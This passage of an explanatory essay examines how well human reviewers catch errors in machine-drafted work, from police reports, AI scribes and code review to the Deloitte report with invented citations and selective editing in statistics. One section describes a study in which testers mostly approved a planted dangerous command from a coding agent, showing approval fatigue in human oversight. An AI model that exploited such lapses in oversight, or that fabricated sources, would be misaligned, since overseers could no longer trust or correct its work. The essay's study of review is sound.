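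Without the AI's drafts, it is impossible to measure what officers changed. If a report says that a suspect made a threatening gesture, the officer may have seen it and added it, or the AI may have guessed it from the audio. An accurate report may have begun as a good draft that nobody read or as a bad one that the officer carefully corrected. An auditor with the camera footage can look for errors in the final report, but the errors that officers caught were only in the drafts.

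Some police departments could not count their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to produce a list of them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months, but only because it required a disclosure sentence that staff could search for. Axon, which makes Draft One, did track which reports had used it.

Axon has defended its decision not to store the original draft. At a roundtable, one of its product managers said the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. Extra copies of sensitive text do carry risks. But EFF replies that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, combines the work of two authors. An auditor has to be able to separate the AI's text from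 the officer's to find out whether the officer checked the AI's work. Defendants may also need the first draft to challenge the final report.

These findings describe Draft One in mid-2025, and Axon may have changed it since. California later passed a law requiring police to keep the first draft for as long as the final report.

Saved drafts could also help explain an early result. Stanley cites a randomised trial in one police department in which officers with AI drafts finished their reports no faster than officers without them. The officers with drafts may have used the time they saved on typing to correct them, which would be reassuring, or they may have found the drafts unhelpful.

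### Dictated notes with every version saved

American hospitals have used software to draft medical notes for much longer, and some of their records show review working very well. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. The researchers had the audio and all three versions, so they could count the errors at every stage.

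| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists reduced errors from 8,161 to 461, or by 94 per cent. By comparison, the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught about a third of the errors in AI-drafted replies.

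Several things probably helped the transcriptionists. They could check the text against the recording, and correcting text was their whole job. Errors were also common, at about one for every 14 words, so there were no long stretches of correct text to dull their attention. Many errors were obvious nonsense, as when "follow up in 3 to 5 d" became "neck veins are evaluated". Zhou and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study can't show which of these mattered most.

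The doctors then removed 29 per cent of the remaining errors, including about half of the clinically significant ones. That share is modest, but the transcriptionists had already fixed the easy errors, and a doctor may reasonably leave minor ones, such as a missing "the", uncorrected.

But some doctors clearly didn't read carefully. Transcriptionists left a blank for the doctor to fill in wherever they couldn't make out a word, and 16 of the signed notes still contained blanks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant. The blanks served the same purpose as Draft One's placeholders, and leaving either in a signed document is good evidence of poor review. A deleted placeholder is much weaker evidence of good review, because the officer may have removed it without adding anything.

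The hospitals' timestamps were less informative. They recorded when a note was returned and when the doctor signed it, but not how long the doctor spent reading it. The median "physician review time" was almost a day and the longest was 146 days because it included the time notes sat in a queue.

The true number of errors after review may be somewhat higher than the table shows. The students who prepared the answer key listened to the recordings but used the transcriptionists' notes as a reference, so they may have overlooked some of the transcriptionists' mistakes. When two annotators marked the same 33 notes, each missed about 22 per cent of the errors the other found. But missed errors could hardly account for a drop from 7.4 errors per 100 words to 0.4.

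### From transcriptionists to AI scribes

Zhou and colleagues warned that errors might increase if hospitals moved the editing from transcriptionists to busy clinicians. AI scribes now generally work this way, drafting a note from the audio of a consultation for the clinician to check and approve.

A clinician's check of a scribe's note is also harder than a transcriptionist's check. A transcriptionist has to make the text match the recording, while the clinician must also decide whether the scribe left out anything important. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, reports that scribes invented content in 1.47 per cent of the sentences in their notes and omitted 3.45 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts. Reviewers classed 44 per cent of the invented sentences and 17 per cent of the omissions as errors that could change a patient's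 diagnosis or treatment.

O'Kane and colleagues found few studies that measured how much editing the notes needed. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes per note.

Surveys are a poor substitute for logs. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, 141 of whom used AI scribes. Among those users, 41 per cent said they corrected nearly all of their AI-generated notes, while 16 per cent said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The second group may have had better notes, simpler consultations or less interest in checking. Finding out why they made fewer corrections would require comparing their drafts with their final notes and with what the patients said.

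Some products delete the audio and transcripts, which may make that comparison impossible. O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. Patients have a strong interest in privacy, so rather than keep every recording indefinitely, a clinic could keep a small sample, with their consent, for long enough to audit the notes.

### What edits reveal about review

A log of edits is easy to misread, as the Dartmouth-led study of patient messages shows. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) gave language models real and synthetic patient messages, along with a summary of the patient's medical record, and compared each model's draft with a reply that a clinician had written. A judge model identified matching content. Anything found only in the clinician's reply counted as text to add, and anything only in the draft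 as text to delete.

The best commercial model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra guidance, included 43 per cent of what the clinician had written, but only 20 per cent of its draft matched the clinician's reply. The researchers combined the two figures into a single score and estimated that the best drafts would reduce editing by 25 to 26 per cent.

They also tried using one clinician's reply as the draft for another, which would have reduced editing by only 24 per cent. Clinicians evidently write quite different replies to the same message, so heavy editing may reflect a doctor's preference rather than a bad draft. Conversely, several of Biro and colleagues' physicians edited a draft but left its dangerous error in place. To interpret a log of edits, therefore, somebody has to judge whether the changes fixed anything.

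Some differences were substantive. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies, but models without extra guidance did so in 2 per cent. Dartmouth's article about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking medicine for acid reflux. The AI's reply discussed her diet, while a physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

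The article says physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would spend writing replies themselves. This may be true, but the study did not time anyone or log live edits. The article also says the patient portal uses AI to draft replies, but according to the paper, the researchers could not use their models on live messages. The researchers collected about 146,000 conversations, but they used 144,000 of them to train models and tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

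One of the researchers, a family doctor, guesses in the article that drafts help substantially only when the physician edits less than 30 per cent of the content. Even a colleague's reply would not meet that threshold, because the clinician would delete about three-quarters of it.

Records from live clinics give some reason for optimism. Clinicians ignore many of the AI-drafted messages, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that the drafts clinicians did use in pilot projects nearly always needed editing before they could send them. These clinicians were not approving whatever the AI wrote. However, the need for editing also limited the benefit. Many clinicians felt that the drafts eased their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

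### When the amount of work doubles

Software companies keep unusually complete records of review. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request (PR), and a colleague normally reviews it before it is merged into the main code. The system saves the proposed change, the reviewer's comments and the final version.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such records to study a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (PRs) between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 44 PRs a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company's total number of PRs rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer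 had about twice as much to review.

| Share of PRs | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Since there were about three times as many PRs, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Among PRs that people reviewed, the share approved without comment rose from about 56 to 69 per cent.

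The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. That is roughly what one would expect if reviewers were still trying but had time for only a fixed number of thorough reviews, and so approved the extra pull requests without one.

PRs that received a commented review also took longer. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase, 114 hours at the worst point and 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays later fell mainly because more PRs went through without a commented review.

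He and colleagues nevertheless found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of PRs that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The lost human review may not have been catching much, or the AI tools may have caught the same faults. Reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. Programmers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written PR, which suggests that they were generally busy rather than cleaning up mistakes.

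These measures may instead have been too crude to show the damage. Once reviewers become more lenient, a steady merge rate is weak evidence of code quality. Reversals only count faults that someone noticed and chose to fix in that way, so they miss security holes, slow deterioration and bugs that nobody has found yet. Calling the merge rate "flat" is also generous, since the share of PRs that were not merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. He and colleagues say that they cannot rule out a loss of quality.

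The records support only the conclusion that the company roughly doubled each developer's output without an obvious short-term collapse. They do not show that human review was unnecessary. To test that, the company could have experienced programmers thoroughly review a random sample of silently approved PRs. Even if they found few problems, silent approval would still have a drawback, because programmers also use code review to learn how their colleagues' code works.

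It is also unclear whether reviewers treat AI-written code less carefully than other code. In He and colleagues' data, AI-labelled PRs were about as likely to get a human review as other PRs by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merge. The fall in review therefore seems to have come from the volume of work and the company's response to it, rather than from special trust in AI code.

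*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors caused it. The review rate fell below 30 per cent for a group the paper calls "fleet operators", who were apparently heavy users of coding agents. But this group's rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

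### Approving a coding agent's commands

People also review coding agents while they are working, before there is a finished PR. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

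The 97 per cent figure proves little by itself, but the figure for plans shows that users don't approve everything the agent proposes. A plan may be easier to judge than a single technical command, and it appears less often. Users can also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

To measure how often people catch dangerous permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it.

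Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue and is much steeper than in most vigilance experiments. Some of it may have occurred because people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner, so the later results may include more of the careless testers.

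The testers were also working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and developers might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the check or the testers would have stopped a safe one.

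The testers added very little to the automated check. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of those (about 5 per cent), compared with about 15 per cent of the commands the check caught. The commands the check missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to spot too, much like the plausible wrong figures that both of the housing agency's clerks missed.

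Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice assumes that people read more carefully when more is at stake. This may well be true, but the testers' results can't confirm it, because nothing the testers approved could do any harm.

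## Incidents examined after the fact

Published mistakes can show how people review work when the results matter. If outsiders find invented sources in a government report, the organisation responsible has to explain itself, and its letters and emails sometimes become public. This happened with a report the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025.

### A welfare review with invented sources

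In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which an automated system penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The review included comparing the system's code with the law. Deloitte delivered a "Statement of Assurance" in June 2025 and a 237-page final report on 4 July.

Deloitte explained how it had used AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, included in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). Before using an AI tool to analyse the computer code, Deloitte had proposed it and set out the risks, and the department had agreed after an assessment. At the very end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house chatbot to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the footnotes in the required style, tasks that must have looked clerical.

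Deloitte traced the wrong footnotes to these tools. The risk assessment had covered the use of AI that seemed risky, but the known errors came from a seemingly harmless use. The housing agency would run a similar risk if someone asked a chatbot to tidy up the notes after the director had approved the quarterly report.

The report cited two books that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, had never written. One of them appeared in six footnotes, with different page numbers. The report also cited a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams and attributed a quotation to "Justice Davis" in paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The judge's name is Davies, the order has no such paragraphs, and the case number the report gave belonged to an unrelated migration case.

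### What the department checked

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations looked at the references before publication. Its *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025) include an email of 1 July in which an official listed 12 "formatting issues". Nine were broken links, affecting 11 footnotes. Some addresses contained a stray space, while others led to a "page not found" message. A link can be broken because of a typing error or because the page never existed, but the official listed all nine as formatting issues.

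The footnotes for the invented books had no links to test, so someone would have had to search for the titles to discover that the books did not exist. The email gave the department until the end of the next day to comment, and Deloitte one more day to make changes and remove the "DRAFT" watermark.

After outsiders complained, the department's staff checked the final report's roughly 140 references one by one and marked about a third as needing review. Many faults were minor, such as a wrong year or two authors with their first names swapped. But for about 20 references, the staff noted that they could not find the source or that it did not exist.

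At that rate, a spot check of ten random references before publication would have had about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one that could not be traced.

The staff's own check also missed errors. Five footnotes cited the same ombudsman's report as "No 3 of 2017", although it was No 2. The staff caught the wrong number in three of them and marked the other two as accurate. They also accepted an article by the academic Terry Carney as appearing in one journal in the statement and in a different journal in the final report. Five footnotes are far too few to estimate a catch rate, and a wrong report number does little harm. But the staff missed these errors while checking documents they knew contained invented references, and most reviewers have less warning than that.

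### How outsiders found the errors

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the media about the references. According to Newsday (2025), he found up to 20 errors. He noticed the first immediately because he had never heard of Crawford's supposed book and its title seemed to be outside her field. An official testing links would not have had that knowledge, although a library search would also have exposed the error.

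Rudge considered the invented quotation more serious than the invented books because it misstated the law in what was effectively an audit of legal compliance. Deloitte's staff had given the AI tool a prepared summary of the case to shorten. If the quotation was not in that summary, comparing the two versions would have exposed it.

On 22 August, a journalist asked the department about the two books and the articles by Adams and Carney. Deloitte drafted a press statement saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". It also assured the department in writing that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about the court quotation, which was in the report's main text. Deloitte had apparently vouched for the whole report after checking only the references the journalist had first asked about.

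Its first corrections were also odd. It proposed the same real book chapter for all six footnotes citing the invented book, although they had cited different pages. It replaced Adams's nonexistent article on social security with a real one about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office, and added a second reference.

Deloitte then reviewed both documents under the direction of its chief risk officer, and the department published the corrected report on 3 October. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported that this version contained new citation errors, and that two academics whose work it cited doubted that the work was relevant. The department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page, 2025).

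Rudge said the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones. Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* quotes him as taking this to mean that the original claim had not come from any particular source. An author who looks for a source only after writing a sentence can end up citing a real source for a false statement, though Deloitte might reply that several sources supported the claim all along.

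A reviewer who wants to rule this out has to check that each source exists and that it supports the sentence citing it. The department's spreadsheet recorded only whether the sources existed and their details were right. Deciding whether a source supports a sentence can require judgement. The journalist wrote that Deloitte had cited Carney's article to justify something the article argued against, and Deloitte called the apparent conflict "misguided". A reviewer would have to read the article to decide who was right.

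### Conflicting accounts of Deloitte's review

Deloitte has described its review of the AI output in two ways, the first of which sounds like inattentive review and the second more like skipped review. In its September letter to the finance department, it wrote that staff had been trained to check AI output against sources, and that their review had corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

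RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a repost of a newspaper article, gives a third account. An unnamed source said Deloitte's internal review had linked the problems to human error, without deciding whether staff had misused AI tools.

These accounts may all be partly true. Somebody could have read the footnotes and corrected a few without comparing them with the sources. That would be a review in the ordinary sense, but not the kind Deloitte's training called for. The number of untraceable references makes this more likely than a careful check that missed them. Dissanayake and colleagues found that many of the programmers in their study checked code in a similar way.

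The review was almost certainly possible. Deloitte wrote that its staff had given the AI tool a complete list of sources along with the draft footnotes. If so, a reviewer could have compared each finished footnote with that list.

The public letters and emails don't show whether the review was skipped or inattentive. They don't include the AI's output, earlier versions of the footnotes, or any record of who checked them and for how long. According to Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), also a repost of a newspaper article, the head of the employment department told senators in December that she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output, but she did not know how many. Her testimony suggests that Deloitte blamed individuals, but it doesn't show what they did.

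Deloitte and the employment department also disagreed about disclosure. Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, objected in a letter that nobody had told her department that AI was the cause (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Documents released under FOI*, 2025). Deloitte later updated the report to disclose the AI tool that had analysed the code. The letter listing Deloitte's changes does not include a similar disclosure for the tools that had completed the footnotes, so readers of the corrected report may have learned only about the use of AI that the department had approved.

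### The refund

Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 including tax. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded just over A$97,000, a little over a fifth of the contract's original price of about A$440,000. The finance department gave senators the same figure, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

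Other accounts misstate the refund. iAfrica reports it as $290,000, roughly the value of the whole contract in US dollars, and Raconteur as A$440,000, the full contract price. Like the housing agency's 310, both are real figures from the same story used for the wrong item, and a reader without the original documents would have no reason to doubt them.

### Invented sources in other reports

Several similar cases have since come to light. The table draws on iAfrica, Raconteur and, for the Canadian health plan, Paoli (2025), *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. The details of the KPMG and PwC papers come from *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* and another article, both in The Irish Times.

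| Document | Errors reported | Who reported them | Publisher's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada | At least 4 nonexistent sources in 526 pages | *The Independent*, a local news outlet | Said it had used AI only for a few citations; stood by its recommendations |
| EY Canada's paper on loyalty-scheme fraud | 16 of 27 sources nonexistent, 4 more doubtful | GPTZero | Withdrew the paper |
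| KPMG's paper on excellence in the age of AI | False case studies, including ones on UBS and Britain's National Health Service; no total | GPTZero | Withdrew the paper from some websites |
| Four PwC Middle East papers | Many faulty footnotes, including an apparently invented study; no total | GPTZero | Said it was updating "a limited number" of citations |
| Two threat reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong in one report | Researchers at a German university | Admitted that the reports contained invented sources |
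| South Africa's draft national AI policy | At least 6 of 67 sources invented | Article One, a civil rights group | Withdrew the policy |

GPTZero, which found the errors in the EY, KPMG and PwC papers, sells software that detects AI-written text, so it benefits from the publicity. This gives little reason to doubt its reports of missing sources, since anyone can search for them, and the *Financial Times* verified the PwC findings. GPTZero's estimate of a 72 per cent chance that AI wrote the whole EY paper warrants more caution, because readers cannot check it in the same way.

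None of these publishers has released the records needed to show how the errors got through. PwC said it expected its people to follow its quality control processes, but did not say whether they had. South Africa's communications minister came closest to an explanation when he said it was most plausible that AI-generated citations had been included "without proper verification", which would mean that somebody skipped the check or did it badly.

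The share of wrong references is a rough clue to whether anyone checked them. If GPTZero's count for EY is right, a reviewer who looked up three of the 27 sources at random would have had a 94 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 16 nonexistent ones, so it is unlikely that anyone compared the list with its sources. A reviewer who looked up ten references at random would have had about a 36 per cent chance of missing all six invented ones in South Africa's policy. In the ENISA report, the chance of missing all 26 wrong footnotes would have been about 58 per cent, so ENISA could have carried out an honest spot check and found no errors.

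Each of ENISA's 492 footnotes was easy to check, but checking them all would have taken about 16 hours at two minutes each. Even an attentive reviewer could not have finished in one afternoon, so a full check may have been impossible in the time available. Software that tests whether references exist, a remedy discussed later, would shorten the job.

Some of the errors went beyond the footnotes. Paoli reports that the Newfoundland and Labrador plan used invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. One of these papers listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, alongside six other authors, only three of whom she had worked with. A reviewer who recognised her name might well have found the reference reassuring. KPMG's false case studies were part of its argument about how organisations use AI. A reviewer who only formatted the references would have had no reason to question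 the invented papers or the case studies.

### The errors nobody sees

Incidents like these show that human review can fail, but not how often. When a reviewer catches an invented reference and deletes it, the public never hears about it. Suppose a consulting firm publishes 20 invented references in a year. If its AI tools produced 25, reviewers caught 5 of them, or 20 per cent. If the tools produced 400, reviewers caught 380, or 95 per cent. Newspapers would have the same 20 errors to report in both cases. Deloitte wrote that its Australian staff had corrected some errors in the AI output, but did not say how many.

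The known incidents also over-represent errors that outsiders can check. Anyone can search a library catalogue for a book, but hardly anyone outside the Australian government could check whether the AI tool had understood the welfare system's code, or whether Deloitte had reported its interviews accurately, because the code and the interview records are not public. The released papers contain no independent check of the code analysis. It may have been excellent, but the absence of a scandal about it doesn't show whether it was.

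Deloitte said its findings and recommendations were unaffected, and the department agreed that the report's substance still stood. They may be right, since the review also drew on the code, internal documents and interviews. But outsiders have to take this largely on trust, and the corrected footnotes do not help them judge it.

The finance department, which oversees government contracts, admitted that it had learned of the errors from the media. In October it asked Deloitte what the firm had done to make sure that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere", according to Media Dragon. It also wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the firm's work. Agencies could report only the errors they had noticed, so replies that reported none would be weak reassurance. The department could have learned more by rechecking a random sample of Deloitte's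 other reports. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that by December the department was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers.

The incidents also do not show how much worse AI has made things. People misquoted judges and copied references they had not read long before chatbots, and a wrong year in Deloitte's footnotes could have been human error. Newspapers are also more likely to write about a large firm that sells advice on AI than about a small charity with the same faults. A fair comparison would check the references in random samples of reports from before and after organisations adopted AI.

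From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system used fixed rules to match data and detect unemployment fraud. It made some fraud determinations alone and others with some human involvement. Any difference in error rates between the two groups may not be due to the human involvement, even though comparing them seems like a more direct way to measure what people add.

However, the groups may not be alike. If staff receive the cases that the rules cannot settle, they will make more mistakes than the machine even if they are better at the work. If they mostly receive cases in which the claimant has answered the accusation, they will have more evidence. "Some human involvement" can also mean anything from a full investigation to pressing a button, and a single error rate for the whole group would hide the difference.

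A comparison limited to findings of fraud would also omit the errors that staff caught, because they dismissed those accusations. Suppose a system accuses 1,000 people, 800 of them wrongly. If staff clear 600 of the innocent people and uphold every other accusation, 400 findings of fraud remain, half of them wrong. An auditor who looked only at those findings would report an error rate of 50 per cent and could conclude that the review worked poorly, even though staff had caught three-quarters of the system's errors.

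## Evaluations of selective review in official statistics

Statistical offices often keep both the original and reviewed versions of survey data, so they can measure what the review changed. Outsiders can't do this with a consulting firm's published report. Most of the offices' evidence predates generative AI and concerns mistakes that firms and households made on forms. But like the housing agency, the offices had more doubtful records than people could check, and they have spent about forty years working out which ones to leave unchecked.

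### Why offices stopped checking everything

Analysts traditionally worked through every record that software had flagged as doubtful. As a result, analysts on a US survey of about 25,000 state and local governments spent much of their time on corrections that had little or no effect on the final estimates, according to McKenzie, Craig and Hogue in *Investigation of Selective Editing Procedures for the Annual Survey of Government Finances*.

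A few errors usually cause most of the inaccuracy in a statistic. *Score Functions for Selective Editing of the US Census Bureau Trade Data* (García and Bartha, 2012) cites a 1997 study of salary statistics by Lindell, in which the highest-ranked 20 per cent of erroneous records accounted for 90 per cent of the total adjustment. It also cites Granquist and Kovar's finding that selective editing could cut editing costs by half or more with little effect on the published results.

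Lindell's figure describes errors that somebody had already found. To save work, an office has to pick out the important fifth before anyone reviews the records.

### Scoring a record

The Office for National Statistics' *Selective Editing in Python*, a guide to the software that the UK's statistical office uses for this, gives the following score:

score = 100 × design weight × |reported value − predicted value| / standardising factor.

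The software first takes the difference between the value a firm reported and a predicted value, which is usually the firm's own corrected figure from the previous period, or an estimate if there isn't one. It multiplies this difference by the firm's design weight, roughly the number of firms in the population that this one represents. It then divides by the standardising factor, which is the previous period's estimated total for the firm's group, and multiplies by 100. The result is how much the total would change, as a percentage of the previous total, if the predicted value were correct.

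Statisticians set a threshold for each group. A person validates any record that scores at or above it, and the rest pass unchecked.

The three firms below are hypothetical, and their sales are in thousands of pounds. The standardising factor of 800,000 and the threshold of 0.6 come from the guide's example.

| Firm | Reported | Predicted | Gap | Design weight | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
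| A | 9,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 0.50 | Accept |
| B | 985 | 345 | 640 | 20 | 1.60 | Review |
| C | 772 | 733 | 39 | 20 | 0.10 | Accept |

Firm B's gap could change the total more than Firm A's, although A's is by far the largest. B represents 20 firms, so its gap of 640 counts as 12,800 and could change the total by 1.6 per cent. A represents only itself, so an error of 4,000 would change the total by half a per cent. An analyst scanning the raw figures would probably start with A.

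The score depends on how accurate the predicted value is, and it would miss the housing agency's 310. The AI system copied last quarter's figure, so the reported and predicted values match and the score is zero. If the system had correctly copied 130, the score would have been about 1.9 (assuming a total of 9,300 last quarter), and the clerk would have spent her time checking a correct figure. Statisticians designed the score for mistakes that firms make, and an extraction system can make different ones. The agency would need another test, such as flagging any figure that exactly matches last quarter's.

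A company may export something in March that it didn't export in February, which leaves no previous figure to use. García and Bartha therefore predicted the value of each shipment from its quantity and the median price for that product. They then multiplied the possible effect on the total by a measure of how unusual the price was, so that a record ranks highly if it is both suspicious and influential.

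One of their examples is a $3,024 shipment of heat-resistant ceramic goods, which the Census Bureau's existing procedures gave low priority because its dollar value was small. The filer had reported a quantity of 7,144 instead of 10, which raised the total quantity exported in that category from 83 to 7,217. An office that ranks records by their effect on one total, such as value, can therefore miss an error that badly distorts another, such as quantity.

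### Measuring the error that remains

An office can test a score on old data that analysts have already reviewed in full. It simulates selective review by using the corrected values for the highest-scoring records and the original values for the rest. The absolute pseudo-bias is the size of the difference between the resulting total and the fully reviewed total, divided by the fully reviewed total. If full review of the agency's repairs gives 9,300 and selective review gives 9,330, the pseudo-bias is 30 / 9,300, or about 0.3 per cent.

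In García and Bartha's test on 2004 export data, the pseudo-bias for stainless steel scrap approached zero once analysts had reviewed the top 14 per cent of records. For brown rice, they had to review the top 36 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues cite Latouche and Berthelot's test on a business survey of 987 questionnaires. Staff recontacted 20 per cent of the firms, a computer edited 40 per cent, and the remaining 40 per cent were left uncorrected. For commonly reported items, the estimates came within 0.1 per cent of the final ones.

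Pseudo-bias compares selective review with full review, not with the true values. If analysts missed an error during full review, it remains in both totals and the pseudo-bias doesn't detect it. The test also assumes that analysts would correct the selected records exactly as they did before. People often miss rare targets, so analysts might do better with a shorter list that contains a higher share of errors, but these simulations can't test this.

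McKenzie and colleagues' own results were much less encouraging. They accepted a pseudo-bias of up to 10 per cent, a generous limit, but when they simulated reviewing 55 per cent of county governments, 18 per cent of the county totals they tested still exceeded it. The test was also easier than real review because they calculated the scores from corrections that analysts had already made, which nobody would know in advance.

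The main difficulty was the length of the questionnaire. Counties, cities and towns can report more than a hundred items, some of which change sharply from year to year, and an analyst can't tell from a high score for the whole questionnaire which item to check. Selective editing worked far better for special districts, such as airport authorities, which report far fewer items. Reviewing 15 per cent of these districts was enough to meet the target for most items. For the larger governments, McKenzie and colleagues concluded that the score was more useful for ranking records that had already failed another test.

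The Census Bureau's trade analysts used ranking in a similar way. *Selective Editing Strategies for the U.S. Census Bureau Foreign Trade Data* (Garcia, Gajcowski and Jennings, 2007) reports that the analysts had to review every record the automatic system could not fix, on average more than 600 per analyst each month. The score was meant to change only the order of review. Ordering still helps when a deadline is close, because the least important records then get the most hurried review.

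### Learning from past reviewers

A household's finances can change a lot between surveys, so its previous answers may be poor predictors of its current ones. Forteza and García-Uribe (2025), in *A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data*, instead trained a model to predict which interviews reviewers would find seriously wrong. They used the Bank of Spain's survey of household finances, which covers about 6,300 households each time and collects more than 7,500 variables.

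The company that runs the interviews reviews all of them and refers the most serious problems to the bank. If the bank's reviewers confirm a problem they can't resolve from the file, such as missing income or an undeclared property, they ask the company to phone the household again. Forteza and García-Uribe used these requests as the outcome to predict. In the 2017 and 2020 surveys, reviewers asked for a call-back for about one interview in six.

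The researchers gave several models about 275 pieces of information on each interview, including the household's assets, the time spent on each section, the interviewer's experience and words from the interviewer's comments. The best model combined many small decision trees. The table gives its average results on interviews held back from training.

| Review interviews scoring above | Share of all interviews reviewed | Share of call-back cases found | Share of reviewed interviews that were call-back cases |
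|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 10% | 31% | 52% |
| 0.20 | 25% | 56% | 37% |
| 0.14 | 40% | 71% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 57% | 84% | 25% |

Reviewing a random 40 per cent of interviews would find about 40 per cent of the call-back cases, so 71 per cent is a real improvement. But 29 per cent of the interviews with serious problems would get no review. The model still performed fairly well on the 2022 survey, which was not used to develop it. Given one call-back case and one other interview, it scored the call-back case higher 73 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the earlier data.

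But the model learned to predict reviewers' decisions rather than errors. If reviewers regularly overlooked undeclared rental income, the model would have learned to treat those interviews as correct. The 2022 test couldn't reveal this because it also scored the model against reviewers' decisions.

Those decisions appear to have depended partly on who made them. The reviewer's identity explained about 16 per cent of the variation in the model's prediction errors, compared with 4.5 per cent for the interviewer's identity. The most important predictor in the model was how long fieldwork had been under way, with early interviews more likely to need a call-back. Interviewers make more mistakes when they start, but the bank also reviews many extra interviews at that stage to give them feedback, so the model may partly have learned when reviewers looked hardest.

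Using such a model could lead later models to miss the same kinds of errors. If reviewers open only high-scoring interviews, they will find errors only there, and the next model will be trained on records that show no errors in low-scoring interviews. Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring interviews would help prevent this.

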